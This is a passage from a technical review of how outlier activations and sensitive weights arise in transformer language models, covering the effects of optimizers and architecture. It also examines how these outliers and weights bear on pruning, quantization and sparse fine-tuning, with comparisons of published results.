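That left Adam, the training algorithm behind AdamW, as the main suspected cause. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by the square root of its average squared gradient, so its steps depend on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. Suppose the first gradient for two weights is (4, 2). Adam's first step changes both weights by the same amount, in proportion to (1, 1). If Adam worked in coordinates turned by 45 degrees, the gradient would be (4.24, −1.41) and the step would be proportional to (1, −1). In the original coordinates, that step is (1.41, 0), so only the first weight would change. Plain gradient descent would change the original weights in proportion to (4, 2) whichever coordinates it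 used. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, describe the same difference for a whole network that is rotated, trained and rotated back.

Kaul and colleagues tested Adam directly in GPT-2-style models with 130 million weights. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 70.5 with RMSProp, which also divides by a running average of squared gradients. Kurtosis was between 3.2 and 5.0 with gradient descent, which needed eight times as much training. Their algorithm, OrthoAdam, applies Adam to randomly rotated gradients and rotates the result back. OrthoAdam gave a kurtosis of 3.0 with almost the same perplexity as Adam.

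Adam isn't the only cause. These models also had a single normalization gain and a modified attention formula, softmax-1, that lets a head attend to nothing. Restoring separate gains raised the kurtosis under OrthoAdam to 381, and restoring standard attention raised it to 323. Standard attention doesn't treat any dimension of the stream differently, so something else must have favoured particular dimensions in that model.

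Longer training runs separate the first token, where massive activations usually occur, from the rest. Each of the four models below has a single gain and 130 million weights.

| Algorithm | Attention | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | standard | 514.9 | 141.5 |
| Adam | softmax-1 | 175.4 | 144.2 |
| OrthoAdam | standard | 446.4 | 20.2 |
| OrthoAdam | softmax-1 | 10.1 | 7.3 |

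In these models, attention accounts for most of the first token's excess, and Adam accounts for most of the excess on other tokens. This division did not hold in a Llama-2-style model of the same size, where OrthoAdam alone changed almost nothing, but combining it with the attention change again removed the outliers.

A kurtosis near 3 also doesn't mean that the large values have gone. In the 350-million-weight model, both changes cut the largest entry on ordinary tokens from 3,801 to 333. If the model has GPT-2 Medium's usual 1,024 dimensions and its entries follow a bell curve, a largest entry of 333 implies a vector about 3,100 long. The original vector containing the largest entry was at least 3,801 long. Training may therefore have spread the large values over all the dimensions, much as a rotation would.

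### Training with Muon

Muon, a newer algorithm, treats the whole gradient of a matrix as one object. It decomposes the gradient into singular directions and makes all of the singular values about equal:

$$G = U\Sigma V^\top \;\to\; UV^\top.$$

Muon's update rotates with the coordinates, so Muon doesn't favour individual rows or columns. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) used Muon to train Llama-style models with 1.4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. They report excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3).

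| Training | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 |
| Muon, a single gain and an embedding projection | 0.04 |

Muon alone lowered the figure by only 13%. The third model also had a single gain in each normalization step and an extra learned matrix next to the embeddings, which spreads their outliers over many dimensions. Muon with only one of these changes gave a figure of 67 or 703, depending on the change. With both, the model still had no outliers after a trillion tokens, and training took only 2% longer than with Adam.

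Some current models were pretrained with Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among them, and *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) adds the trillion-weight Kimi K2. These models could still have outlier dimensions, because separate gains and embeddings trained with Adam can produce them.

Switching optimizers after pretraining seems to have little effect. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), models fine-tuned with Muon had lower activation kurtosis than those fine-tuned with Adam on four tasks, higher on two and about the same on two.

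### Changing attention and normalization

Changing the architecture can reduce outliers even in a model trained with Adam. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. The gate can shut off a head's output, so the head doesn't have to direct its attention to an unimportant token, known as an attention sink. In a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion weights, the largest activation, averaged over layers, fell from 1,053 to 94. The share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and perplexity improved from 6.03 to 5.76.

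Gating the value vectors instead lowered the largest activation to 125 but left 29.7% of attention on the first token. Park and colleagues also found attention sinks in their outlier-free model. Massive activations are therefore not the only way to make a sink.

The gate also changes the symmetries. The most effective version has a separate gate for each coordinate of a head's output, so the coordinates inside a head can no longer mix freely and the head's axes are fixed. The model also has fewer outliers in the stream, where the axes are arbitrary.

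In their later work on residual sinks, Qiu and colleagues tested why outliers remain on ordinary tokens. They trained models of 2 billion weights on 120 billion tokens:

| Change | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention and a learned scale before normalization | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention and gated normalization | 430 | 1.951 |
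| Normalization replaced by a separate function for each dimension | 73 | 2.216 |

The last line supports the view that models use outliers to control normalization. Without a shared root mean square, one dimension can't shrink the others, and the outliers mostly disappear, but the model becomes much worse. Cutting off all values above 100 during training made an otherwise standard model fail completely. A gate after normalization can shrink the other dimensions directly, so the model no longer needs large outliers to do it.

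The learned scale in the third line shows how a model can move an outlier without removing it. The scale multiplies each dimension before normalization, and it grew to 7.19 for one dimension. This moved part of the outlier from the activations into a weight, where a search for large values in the stream would miss it.

### Sensitivity along singular directions

Singular directions offer a way to look for concentration without relying on the stored axes. Every matrix is a sum of separate input-output pairs,

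$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top,$$

where v_i is an input direction, u_i an output direction and σ_i the singular value that connects them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, use the relative sizes of these values to identify related models. If W becomes cPWQ, where P and Q are rotations or reorderings and c is a positive number, every singular value grows by the factor c and their ratios stay the same.

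Rescaling a channel can change a matrix's singular values without changing the model's function. For example, an up matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) has two singular values of 1. Multiplying the first row by 10 changes them to 10 and 1, and dividing the matching column of the down matrix by 10 keeps the function the same. A dominant singular direction can therefore also result from how the model is stored.

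Dominant directions matter in practice. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, a study of why repeated edits ruin a model, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept only the largest singular values of Llama 3 8B's feed-forward matrices, enough to make up 5% of the sum of all the singular values. This preserved about 62.6% of the model's performance on language tests.

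They then divided the directions into ten groups with equal shares of the total, and added random changes of the same overall size to one group at a time. Changes to the groups in the top 20% sharply reduced performance, while changes to those in the bottom 30% had little effect. Changes to the output directions had similar effects.

The size of the inputs could explain this result. For a random change of total size ε to a group of n input directions, the expected squared output error is

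$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{n}\sum_{j\in\text{group}}(v_j^\top x)^2.$$

The error depends on how large the inputs are along those directions, not on the singular values. This is the same effect that makes columns with large inputs sensitive, but in rotated coordinates.

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) provide evidence of the link in *Small Singular Values Matter*. They compared the singular values of matrices in BERT, Pythia and Llama-3.1-8B with those that random-matrix theory predicts for a matrix of random numbers. Where the trained values departed from the prediction, the corresponding input directions tended to line up with the main directions in which the activations vary.

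Some of these departures occurred among the smallest singular values. In Pythia's up and down matrices, removing the smallest tenth of the singular values raised perplexity more than removing some of the middle tenths, though removing the largest tenth raised it most. Under the theory, the smallest singular value of a random matrix four times as long as it is wide is a third of the largest, so setting the smallest to zero is a substantial change. Even a much smaller value can matter if the input along its direction is large.

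Staats and colleagues also removed the smallest singular values from BERT's weight matrices, either before or after fine-tuning. The final accuracy dropped substantially only when they removed the values after fine-tuning. They conclude that these values become important during fine-tuning, but fine-tuning could also have repaired the damage caused by removing them beforehand.

The two sets of results are compatible. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues disturbed groups of many directions at the bottom of the range, and the formula averages over all the directions in a group, so a few sensitive ones could go unnoticed. Llama's down matrix also lacked the unusual small values that Staats and colleagues found in Pythia's.

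The matrices from K-FAC allow a test that doesn't depend on rotation or rescaling. The eigenvalues of $WAW^\top G$ stay the same under both, because the changes in W, A and G cancel. If a few eigenvalues held most of the total, the concentration would be a property of the function itself. Comparing the eigenvalues' shares with those of the top channels and dimensions would show how much of the concentration lines up with the stored axes.

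### What belongs to the function?

The concentration of loss in a few feed-forward channels is a property of the function the model computes, so it survives a change of coordinates. Reordering the channels changes only their indices, and neither rescaling nor rotating the residual stream changes their supernode scores. Differences between whole attention heads also survive, but a sensitive value coordinate inside a head may not.

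Sensitive residual dimensions and single super weights depend partly on the choice of coordinates. A rotation could remove every stripe they cause in the maps, but it wouldn't make the model more robust to losing what they carry. Removing the two directions that Llama-2-13B now stores as dimensions 2100 and 4743 would do the same damage after a rotation. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces massive activations to early feed-forward blocks whose output grows roughly with the square of a token's component along a trigger direction. That direction would also survive a rotation.

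Large values keep the most stable positions along the dimensions of the residual stream, which the architecture leaves free to rotate. In *OSC*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) divided the inputs to Qwen3-8B's matrices into small groups and measured how often each group's largest outlier was in its most common position. It was there 60–80% of the time for the query, key and value matrices and 60–70% for gate and up, which all read the stream, but only 20–35% for the down matrix, which reads the channels. An outlier dimension is large on most tokens, while the active channels vary from token to token. A map based on average input size will therefore tend to show dimensions more clearly than channels, although no rotation can remove the channels.

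A pattern that belongs to a model's function can still depend on training. For example, models trained with gated attention learn a different function that relies less on massive activations. Supernodes may also depend on the training algorithm, but nobody seems to have compared their share of the loss in matched models trained with Adam and Muon. Park and colleagues have published their Adam and Muon models, so the supernode score could be calculated for both.

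## What does the structure mean for pruning and quantization?

Rotating the residual stream can hide a sensitive dimension, but it doesn't change how important each feed-forward channel is. Anyone who shrinks a model by deleting whole channels therefore needs to know which ones to keep. Cherilyn and Safaai tested how much the choice matters by deleting half of Llama-3.1-8B's feed-forward channels without retraining the model.

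### Deleting whole channels

SCAR, a new pruning method, deletes the channels with the lowest estimated effect on the loss but never deletes a supernode, a channel in the top 1% of its layer by that estimate. One version also spares part of the read halo, the channels in the next layer that rely most on the dimensions the supernodes write to. SCAR was compared with several other ways of choosing channels. Most existing methods score single weights, so the scores of all the weights in each channel were added up.

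| Basis for choosing channels | Supernodes deleted | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0% | 6.2 |
| Weight magnitude | 41.7% | 9,790 |
| Wanda (weight size × input size) | 24.3% | 989.2 |
| RIA (a relative version of Wanda) | 15.5% | 109.7 |
| Activation size | 19.6% | 65.5 |
| Effect on the loss, sparing supernodes | 0% | 55.8 |
| The same, also sparing part of the halo | 0% | 42.6 |

Perplexity rose to 811,894 when the procedure was forced to delete supernodes first. The model has 4,576 supernodes, about 2% of the 229,376 channels that a 50% cut removes. Deleting the same number of other channels did far less damage.

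Even the best model in the table is badly damaged. Its perplexity is almost seven times the original model's, and its score on MMLU, a four-choice exam covering 57 subjects, fell from 69% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Ranking channels by activation size gave the same MMLU score and a perplexity of 65.5, although it deleted a fifth of the supernodes. RIA deleted fewer supernodes but did more harm, so the number lost doesn't determine the damage by itself. Which ones are lost may matter more, because a single channel can account for a third of its layer's estimated effect.

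The rule against deleting supernodes made almost no difference at this level of pruning. When Cherilyn and Safaai kept their ranking but protected random channels instead, perplexity was 55.9, compared with 55.8 when they protected the supernodes. The ranking already places supernodes far above the pruning cutoff, so the gain over Wanda comes from the estimate of the loss.

The benefit of sparing the halo is uncertain. In separate controlled runs, sparing it made no difference at a 50% cut (24.95 against 24.94) and helped only when the cut reached 70% (423 against 629). The choice of sample text can matter as much. One version of SCAR improved from 55.7 to 40.3 when it used 128 passages of web text instead of 64 from Wikipedia.

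The advantage over Wanda also varies between models. The table gives perplexity after a 50% cut.

| Model | Wanda | SCAR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 989.2 | 55.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 352.0 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 89.1 | 21.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 62.0 | 19.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 15.4 | 10.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15.2 | 15.4 |

OLMo-2-7B has the most concentrated loss of the five smaller models, yet SCAR has no advantage on that model. A simpler score can evidently work well even when the loss depends on very few channels, perhaps because it happens to keep those channels.

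These tests leave out retraining, which can repair some of the damage. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), for example, combines structured pruning with knowledge distillation, in which the smaller model learns to imitate the larger one.

### Deleting single weights

Deleting the same share of feed-forward weights individually does much less harm than deleting whole channels. The original version of Wanda, which selects single weights, raised Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity from 6.2 to only 9.3. Selecting weights individually lets an engineer keep the few useful weights in a minor channel and delete the useless ones from a vital channel.

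Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced Wanda. Its score for a weight is

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2,$$

where the second factor is the overall size of input j across a sample of text. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the squared score is proportional to the output error from deleting the weight. A large input raises the scores of its whole column, so Wanda tends to protect the columns that read outlier dimensions.

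Wanda compares weights only within their own row and removes the same fraction from each row. This is more restrictive than ranking weights across the whole matrix, but Sun and colleagues found that comparing within rows consistently worked better in language models, even when they scored weights by magnitude alone. They found no such advantage in image classifiers.

A likely reason is that the score contains no output gradient, so it doesn't reflect how much each row matters to the loss. Suppose the inputs are equal and the matrix has the rows (0.5, 0.2) and (0.05, 0.02). Ranking all the weights together and deleting the lower half would remove the entire second row, even if the model depends on that row's output. Ranking within rows deletes 0.2 and 0.02, so each output keeps its larger term.

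Whole columns can still lose their weights, because a column of small weights may lose the comparison in every row. *RT-Lynx* (2026) describes this problem as channel corruption, in which pruning removes too many of the weights belonging to one input or output. RIA reduces it by measuring each weight against the rest of its row and column. Park (2026), in *CRePE*, gives a formula for the score that simplifies to

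$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\left(\frac{1}{R_i} + \frac{1}{C_j}\right)\lVert X_j\rVert_2,$$

where $R_i$ is the total size of the weights in row i and $C_j$ is the total for column j. The example below has equal inputs and gives each weight with its relative importance in brackets.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 4 (1.37) | 1 (0.53) |
| Row 2 | 3 (1.03) | 2 (1.07) |

If one weight per row had to be deleted, Wanda would delete the 1 and the 2, which empties column 2. RIA would delete the 1 and the 3, so the model can still use both inputs.

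RIA normally also takes the square root of the input size, which weakens the influence of outliers. *Symmetric Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this setting worked best in several pruning methods.

The following results are for deleting half of the weights, with no restriction on their positions.

| Model | Intact | Magnitude | Wanda | RIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 16.02 | 6.92 | 6.81 |
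| Llama-3-8B | 6.14 | 205.46 | 9.40 | 9.34 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6.46 | 11.94 | 8.49 | 7.94 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8.64 | 1,243.50 | 10.67 | 9.41 |

RIA's advantage is small in the Llama models, but in Qwen3.5-9B it removes more than 60% of the increase in perplexity that Wanda causes.

Most of the benefit in Llama-2-7B seems to come from treating rows evenly. Park found a perplexity of 6.83 with the row term alone, 7.49 with the column term alone and 6.81 with both. Dividing by the row total doesn't change the order of weights within a row, so the row term has much the same effect as Wanda's comparison rule. *Symmetric Pruning of Large Language Models* reports instead that column sums matter more. The two results may not conflict, because papers differ in which axis they call a column.

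CRePE adds a third term that compares each weight with its diagonal neighbours. Reordering the rows and columns of most matrices would change this term without changing what the model computes. CRePE lowered perplexity only from 6.81 to 6.74 in Llama-2-7B and from 9.412 to 9.403 in Qwen3.5-9B. Park also used perplexity on the same benchmark to choose the settings, so these gains are poor evidence that neighbouring weights matter together.

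### Pruning patterns that hardware can use

Scattered zeros usually need special software before they make a model faster. Nvidia's chips can speed up a more regular pattern called 2:4 sparsity, in which at most two of every four consecutive weights in a row are nonzero. The 4:8 pattern is slightly looser and allows four nonzero weights in every eight. Both patterns remove half of the weights, but they lose more accuracy than removing the same number without restricting their positions. The table gives average accuracy over seven tests after pruning with Wanda.

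| Model | Intact | Any positions | 4:8 | 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 59.7% | 56.2% | 52.5% | 48.8% |
| Llama-2-70B | 67.1% | 67.0% | 66.1% | 64.1% |

The larger model loses much less. The pattern still degrades newer models. With RIA, it raises Qwen3.5-9B's perplexity from 9.41 to 14.60.

The restriction does more harm when sensitive columns are adjacent. If four adjacent columns all have large inputs, a 2:4 pattern deletes half of their weights, even if the rest of each row is useless. *EGGS-PTP* (2025) describes a method that adds up the RIA scores in each column, sorts the columns by their totals and assigns them to the groups in turn. With eight columns and two groups, the two most important columns go to different groups. Reordering the columns doesn't change the model's output before pruning, as long as the inputs are reordered to match.

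However, keeping more of the total score doesn't always reduce the error. *PermLLM* (2025) reports that choosing the column order this way can increase it, and proposes learning the order instead. Reordering the columns can't help a sensitive row, because the 2:4 pattern deletes half the weights in every row.

### Storing sensitive weights separately

In quantization, engineers can give the sensitive weights more bits than the rest. SpQR, the method behind the sensitivity maps of Llama-65B, rounds most weights to three or four bits and keeps up to about 1% of them at 16 bits. Each 16-bit weight takes about 32 bits in total, because SpQR also stores its column number. Keeping 1% of the weights this way adds about 0.3 bits per weight on average.

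SpQR also gives each group of 8 to 32 neighbouring weights its own rounding scale, so that a sensitive segment of a row doesn't share its scale with unrelated weights. Storing this many scales would normally take too much memory, so SpQR rounds the scales too.

SpQR compressed Llama-7B to an average of 3.94 bits per weight with a perplexity of 5.87, compared with 5.68 for the uncompressed model and 6.13 for GPTQ at four bits. The compressed model ran no faster than the 16-bit original with PyTorch's standard routine for sparse matrices, so Dettmers and colleagues wrote their own, which made the compressed model 20% to 30% faster than the original. Their routine benefits from clustering because sensitive weights in the same row sit next to each other in memory.

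Yu and colleagues avoid most of this overhead by protecting only the super weights, and they found at most six of these in any model. They limit the size of the large weights, round the whole matrix to four bits and then restore the super weights. When larger blocks of weights shared a scale, this method lost less accuracy than plain rounding, although accuracy still fell as the blocks grew.

They used the same idea for activations, keeping one massive activation at full precision while rounding the other activations and the weights to eight bits. Llama-7B's perplexity was 5.74, compared with 5.83 for plain rounding and 5.71 for SmoothQuant, which rescales every input dimension to make the activations easier to round. The benefit depends on the model. Protecting the activation lowered perplexity from 8.70 to 7.80 in OLMo-7B, but only from 5.32 to 5.31 in Mistral-7B.

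Some methods protect super weights without identifying them. AWQ scales up important columns before rounding, and Yu and colleagues found that it multiplied Llama-7B's super weight by 12.

### Sharing scales along a column

Another response is to change which weights share a scale. Weights are usually grouped by row. A column with a large input has one sensitive weight in each row, and the other weights in that weight's group can increase its error. Grouping by column instead makes the sensitive weights share scales only with each other.

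Heo and colleagues first tested column grouping with simple four-bit rounding in Llama-2-7B. Grouping by column only in the query, key, value and down matrices, which receive the largest activations, raised the MMLU score from 44.54% to 45.21%. Grouping every matrix by column lowered it to 44.38%, so column grouping can reduce accuracy in matrices where large activations are not the main problem.

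A fixed rule isn't reliable either. When they used GPTQ on Llama-2-13B, grouping those same four matrices by column gave 48.93%, worse than the 50.56% from row groups alone. AdaDim, their method of choosing the better direction for each matrix, scored 52.27%.

At three bits, AdaDim raised the MMLU score of a 7B Llama model by 4.7 points over simple rounding. The gains are often smaller with methods that already compensate for their errors, such as GPTQ. For Vicuna-7B, AdaDim added 1.1 points to simple rounding but only 0.1 to GPTQ.

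Column groups don't need a special routine for scattered weights. They suit methods that round only the weights, because the software can convert the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying. Fast eight-bit multiplication, which rounds the activations too, requires the conventional row groups.

### Rotating the matrix

A third response is to remove the outliers by changing the coordinates. QuIP multiplies a weight matrix by random rotations U and V on its two sides before rounding it, and the model undoes them when it runs:

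$$Wx = U^\top\,(UWV^\top)\,(Vx).$$

Each entry of the rotated matrix is a mixture of all the original weights. A lone weight of 2 in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would change a typical entry by only about 0.0005, so it would no longer widen the rounding range.

Rotating a weight matrix before rounding helps only if the matrix has such outliers. Li and colleagues tested random rotations with simple three-bit rounding and found that they greatly reduced the rounding error in the first layer but had little effect in later ones. In most matrices in those later layers, the weights already roughly followed a bell curve. A rotation turns one bell curve into another of the same width, so it hardly shrinks the range of the weights.

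Their own method, ICQuant, separates the largest 5% of weights in each row from the rest. These weights take up about half of the range, so giving the two groups separate scales saves roughly one bit per weight. To record the positions cheaply, ICQuant stores the gap between one large weight and the next instead of full column numbers. If a fraction γ of the weights is large and each gap uses b bits, the expected cost per weight is at most

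$$\gamma b\left(1 + \frac{1}{e^{\gamma(2^b-1)}-1}\right).$$

With γ = 0.05 and b = 6, this comes to 0.31 bits. The method works because the large weights are spread evenly along most rows, so very long gaps between them are rare. If the large weights were clustered, an engineer could first shuffle the columns.

The table compares one result at about four bits for each response and includes baselines for the first two. QuIP# is a successor to QuIP that also rounds several weights together. Its figure excludes later fine-tuning.

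| Method | Model | Bits per weight | Intact perplexity | Quantized perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | Llama-7B | 4 | 5.68 | 6.13 | 7.9% |
| SpQR | Llama-7B | 3.94 | 5.68 | 5.87 | 3.3% |
| Simple rounding, row groups | Llama-2-7B | 4, plus scales | 8.79 | 9.22 | 4.9% |
| Simple rounding, some column groups | Llama-2-7B | 4, plus scales | 8.79 | 9.09 | 3.4% |
| QuIP# | Llama-2-7B | 4 | 5.12 | 5.22 | 2.0% |
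| ICQuant | Llama-2-7B | 4.31 | 5.12 | 5.16 | 0.8% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable because the studies measured perplexity differently, as their different scores for the intact Llama-2-7B show. The methods also differ in more than their treatment of outliers. For example, much of QuIP#'s result may come from rounding weights in groups.

At around two bits, which method does better depends on the model and the test. On Llama-3-70B, ICQuant scored 50.7% on a set of difficult science questions, while QTIP, another method that uses rotations, scored 28.0%. On Llama-3-8B, QTIP scored higher, with 44.2% against 35.8%, despite using fewer bits. QTIP also had lower perplexity on both models. Li and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning fitted the 70B model quantized with QTIP too closely to its sample text.

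### Rounding the activations too

Rotations help more when engineers also round the activations, because outlier dimensions are far more extreme than most large weights. For four-bit weights and activations, *OSC* cites accuracy losses of about 3.5 points for QuaRot, which uses fixed rotations, and 1.9 for SpinQuant, which learns them. FlatQuant, which learns more general transformations, loses 1.4 points, while SmoothQuant, which only rescales the dimensions, can lose up to 15. Engineers can build some rotations into the weights in advance, but the software has to compute others while the model runs, which takes time.

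OSC, published in 2026, uses the clustering instead of removing it. It divides a matrix's inputs into groups of 32 and finds the input in each group that is most often the largest outlier. It keeps that input and its column of weights at 16 bits and everything else at four. A matrix with 4,096 inputs has 128 of these columns. Storing them adds half a bit per weight, more than the 0.3 or so for the scattered weights in SpQR, but the columns form a small, regular matrix that the chip can multiply in the ordinary way.

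Outliers at the inputs to the down matrices change position too much for this to work, so OSC uses eight bits there. The table gives Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on four tests of knowledge, mathematics and science.

| Format | Average accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 79.75% | – |
| 4-bit | 73.66% | −6.09 |
| 4-bit, with 8-bit down matrices | 76.17% | −3.58 |
| The same, with fixed 16-bit columns (OSC) | 77.56% | −2.19 |
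| The same, with outliers chosen for each token | 77.45% | −2.30 |

Almost two-thirds of the recovery comes from the eight-bit down matrices and the rest from the fixed columns. Choosing the outliers separately for each token did no better in this model, which suggests that most of the harmful outliers stay in the same columns. In the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, choosing them for each token did slightly better, losing 0.82 points compared with 1.12 for the fixed columns.

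Fixed columns also make fast computation easier, because the chip doesn't have to search for outliers. Zhang and colleagues estimate that OSC with groups of 32 multiplies matrices up to 1.78 times as fast as eight-bit arithmetic. They base this mainly on a model of the chip's performance, so a complete language model may speed up less.

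## Can a model be changed through its most sensitive weights alone?

Engineers who compress a model try to preserve its most sensitive weights. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a new task, could instead change only those weights. This might be an efficient way to change the output, because each of these weights has a large effect on it, but for the same reason even a fairly small change may break the model.

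### Training only the largest weights

Subramanian and colleagues trained only what they call super weights, between 100 and 8,192 of them, in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. They tested the models on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Weights trained | Number | OLMo-1B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.65% | 73.3% |
| "Super weights" | 100 | 25.30% | 26.3% |
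| "Super weights" | 4,096 | 26.30% | 26.1% |
| "Super weights" | 8,192 | about 25% | about 25% |
| 4,096 "super weights" and their neighbours | 36,864 | 25.59% | 26.1% |
| Random weights in the down matrices | 4,096 | 64.18% | – |
| Low-rank update to the down matrices | 1.31 million | 68.77% | – |

The low-rank update (LoRA) adds the product of two thin matrices to each down matrix. It changes every weight, but the change is restricted to a sum of eight outer products.

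The random and low-rank results in the table each come from one run, and their order is uncertain. In OLMo-1B, LoRA on the attention matrices scored 66.88% in one comparison but averaged 62.90% over ten runs in another, below the result for random weights. In OLMo-7B, its ten-run average was 66.05%, worse than no training. The drop to 25% is much too large to be noise of this kind.

Few of the trained weights are super weights in the original sense. Yu and colleagues list only two for OLMo-1B and four for OLMo-7B. Even the smallest trained set has 100 weights, so at least 96 of them must have been chosen by some other rule, most likely magnitude.

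Changing most of these large weights may do little harm. In a smaller Qwen model, Subramanian and colleagues slightly changed the candidate super weights in each layer and compared the effect on the loss with that of changing random weights. The median ratio of the first effect to the second was 1.09, but the highest was 72. A handful of very sensitive weights could therefore have caused the whole collapse. Training the same sets of weights with the published super weights left out would test this.

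Training the sensitive weights along with their neighbours in the matrix is a weak test of whether they have to change together with other weights, because the order of rows and columns is mostly arbitrary. Training each sensitive weight's whole row or column would be a better test.

### Was the learning rate too high?

All these runs used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0001, and Subramanian and colleagues report no search for a better one. They attribute the collapse to a feedback loop in which large gradients cause large updates. But AdamW divides each gradient by its typical size, so updates to weights with large gradients are about the same size as updates to other weights.

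The steps may still be too large for a sensitive weight. If a weight has slope g and curvature h, the step that lowers the loss most is about g/h. Multiplying the weight's input by M multiplies the slope by M and the curvature by M², so the best step shrinks by a factor of M. Subramanian and colleagues derive this 1/M factor and note that Adam doesn't apply it.

The large weights in OLMo-1B had an average magnitude of 0.206, and training changed them by 8.19% on average, or about 0.017. A change of that size shifts the output by more than 8 if the weight's input is 500, but by less than 0.01 if the input is 0.5. The random control therefore trains the same number of weights but doesn't change the output by the same amount.

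In one of the runs with neighbours, the training loss rose from 2 to 202, a common sign that the learning rate is too high. The experiments show only that one training recipe ruins the model. Repeating them at much lower learning rates would show whether the problem is the recipe or the weights themselves are untrainable.

### Training a thousandth of the weights

Guo, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Fine-Tuning of LLMs with Transferable Static Sparsity*, got much better results by selecting weights differently. They trained only the 0.1% of weights with the largest squared gradients on web text, and rounded the rest to four bits so that the model would fit on a small device.

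Their training method needs only forward passes. It moves the chosen weights a small distance ε in a random direction z, then the same distance the other way, and compares the losses:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{L(w+\varepsilon z)-L(w-\varepsilon z)}{2\varepsilon}\,z.$$

The fraction estimates the slope of the loss along z, and η is the learning rate. The table gives average accuracy over eight language tasks.

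| Training | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 52.6% | 56.7% |
| Forward passes, low-rank update | 71.2% | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Forward passes, all weights | 73.1% | 74.1% | 72.9% |
| Forward passes, sensitive 0.1% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 73.3% |
| Ordinary gradients with Adam, all weights | 82.3% | 82.3% | 76.5% |

Changing only the sensitive weights worked best among the methods that use only forward passes. A random direction through billions of weights mostly changes weights that hardly affect the loss, which makes the gradient estimate noisy. Guo and colleagues found that 0.1% to 1% of the weights account for about half of the total squared gradient. Restricting the random direction to those weights keeps about half of the signal while leaving out at least 99% of the weights.

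Ordinary gradients already give a separate slope for every weight, so this advantage may not apply to them. The results support training sensitive weights when there isn't enough memory to compute ordinary gradients, but they don't show that these are the best weights to train in general.

Exactly which weights are chosen seems to matter less than the rule for choosing them. In Mistral-7B, the top 0.1% of weights chosen using web text overlapped by only about 30%, on average, with the top 0.1% chosen using a task's own examples. Yet in Llama-2-7B, both choices gave similar accuracy. Guo and colleagues did not map where the chosen weights lie, but squared gradients are often large in columns with large inputs, so many of the chosen weights probably share columns.

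### Why did one study fail and the other succeed?

| | Subramanian and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | apparently mostly magnitude | squared gradient |
| Share of the model | up to 0.0006% | 0.1% |
| Training | gradients, AdamW | forward passes only |
| Learning rate | the same for every set | tuned for each selection |

The tasks can't explain the difference, because both studies used WinoGrande, a two-choice test of common sense. Training 100 large weights lowered OLMo-1B's accuracy on it from 61.6% to 53.2%. In Guo and colleagues' study, training raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 66.2% to 73.6% on WinoGrande and from 86.8% to 88.9% on ARC-Easy.

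The selection rule is a more likely cause. Guo and colleagues found that the largest weights usually don't have unusually large gradients, so the two studies probably trained mostly different weights. In training that used only forward passes, updating the largest weights also worked less well than updating the smallest ones.

The learning rate probably matters too. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the best rate was 0.000001 for the sensitive 0.1% and 0.0005 for random weights. The steps Guo and colleagues used grow with the slope, so the best rate should fall with M². With Adam, it should fall only with M, so the 500-fold gap would shrink to about 22-fold.

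In training runs that updated only 0.001% of the weights, the largest weights worked best at learning rates 10 to 20 times lower than random ones did. This is direct evidence that a learning rate suited to random weights can be too high for a small set of large weights.

Liu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT the Veil for the Truth*, provide a stronger counterexample because they used ordinary gradients. They approximated each matrix by its largest singular components and selected the 5% of positions with the largest values in the approximation. They then trained the original weights at those positions, updating the selection during training.

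These weights are very sensitive. Random noise with a scale of 0.01 sharply raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity and, in a version trained on mathematics, cut arithmetic accuracy to zero. The same noise had little effect on weights chosen in other ways. Yet training the sensitive 5% gave the best average on eight tests of common sense:

| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 81.25% | 83.46% |
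| All weights | 83.53% | 86.64% |
| Sensitive 5% | 84.66% | 87.88% |

Sensitivity to noise therefore doesn't make a weight untrainable. The selection may also favour particular rows and columns. If the approximation keeps only one component, its entries are

$$W'_{ij} = \sigma u_i v_j,$$

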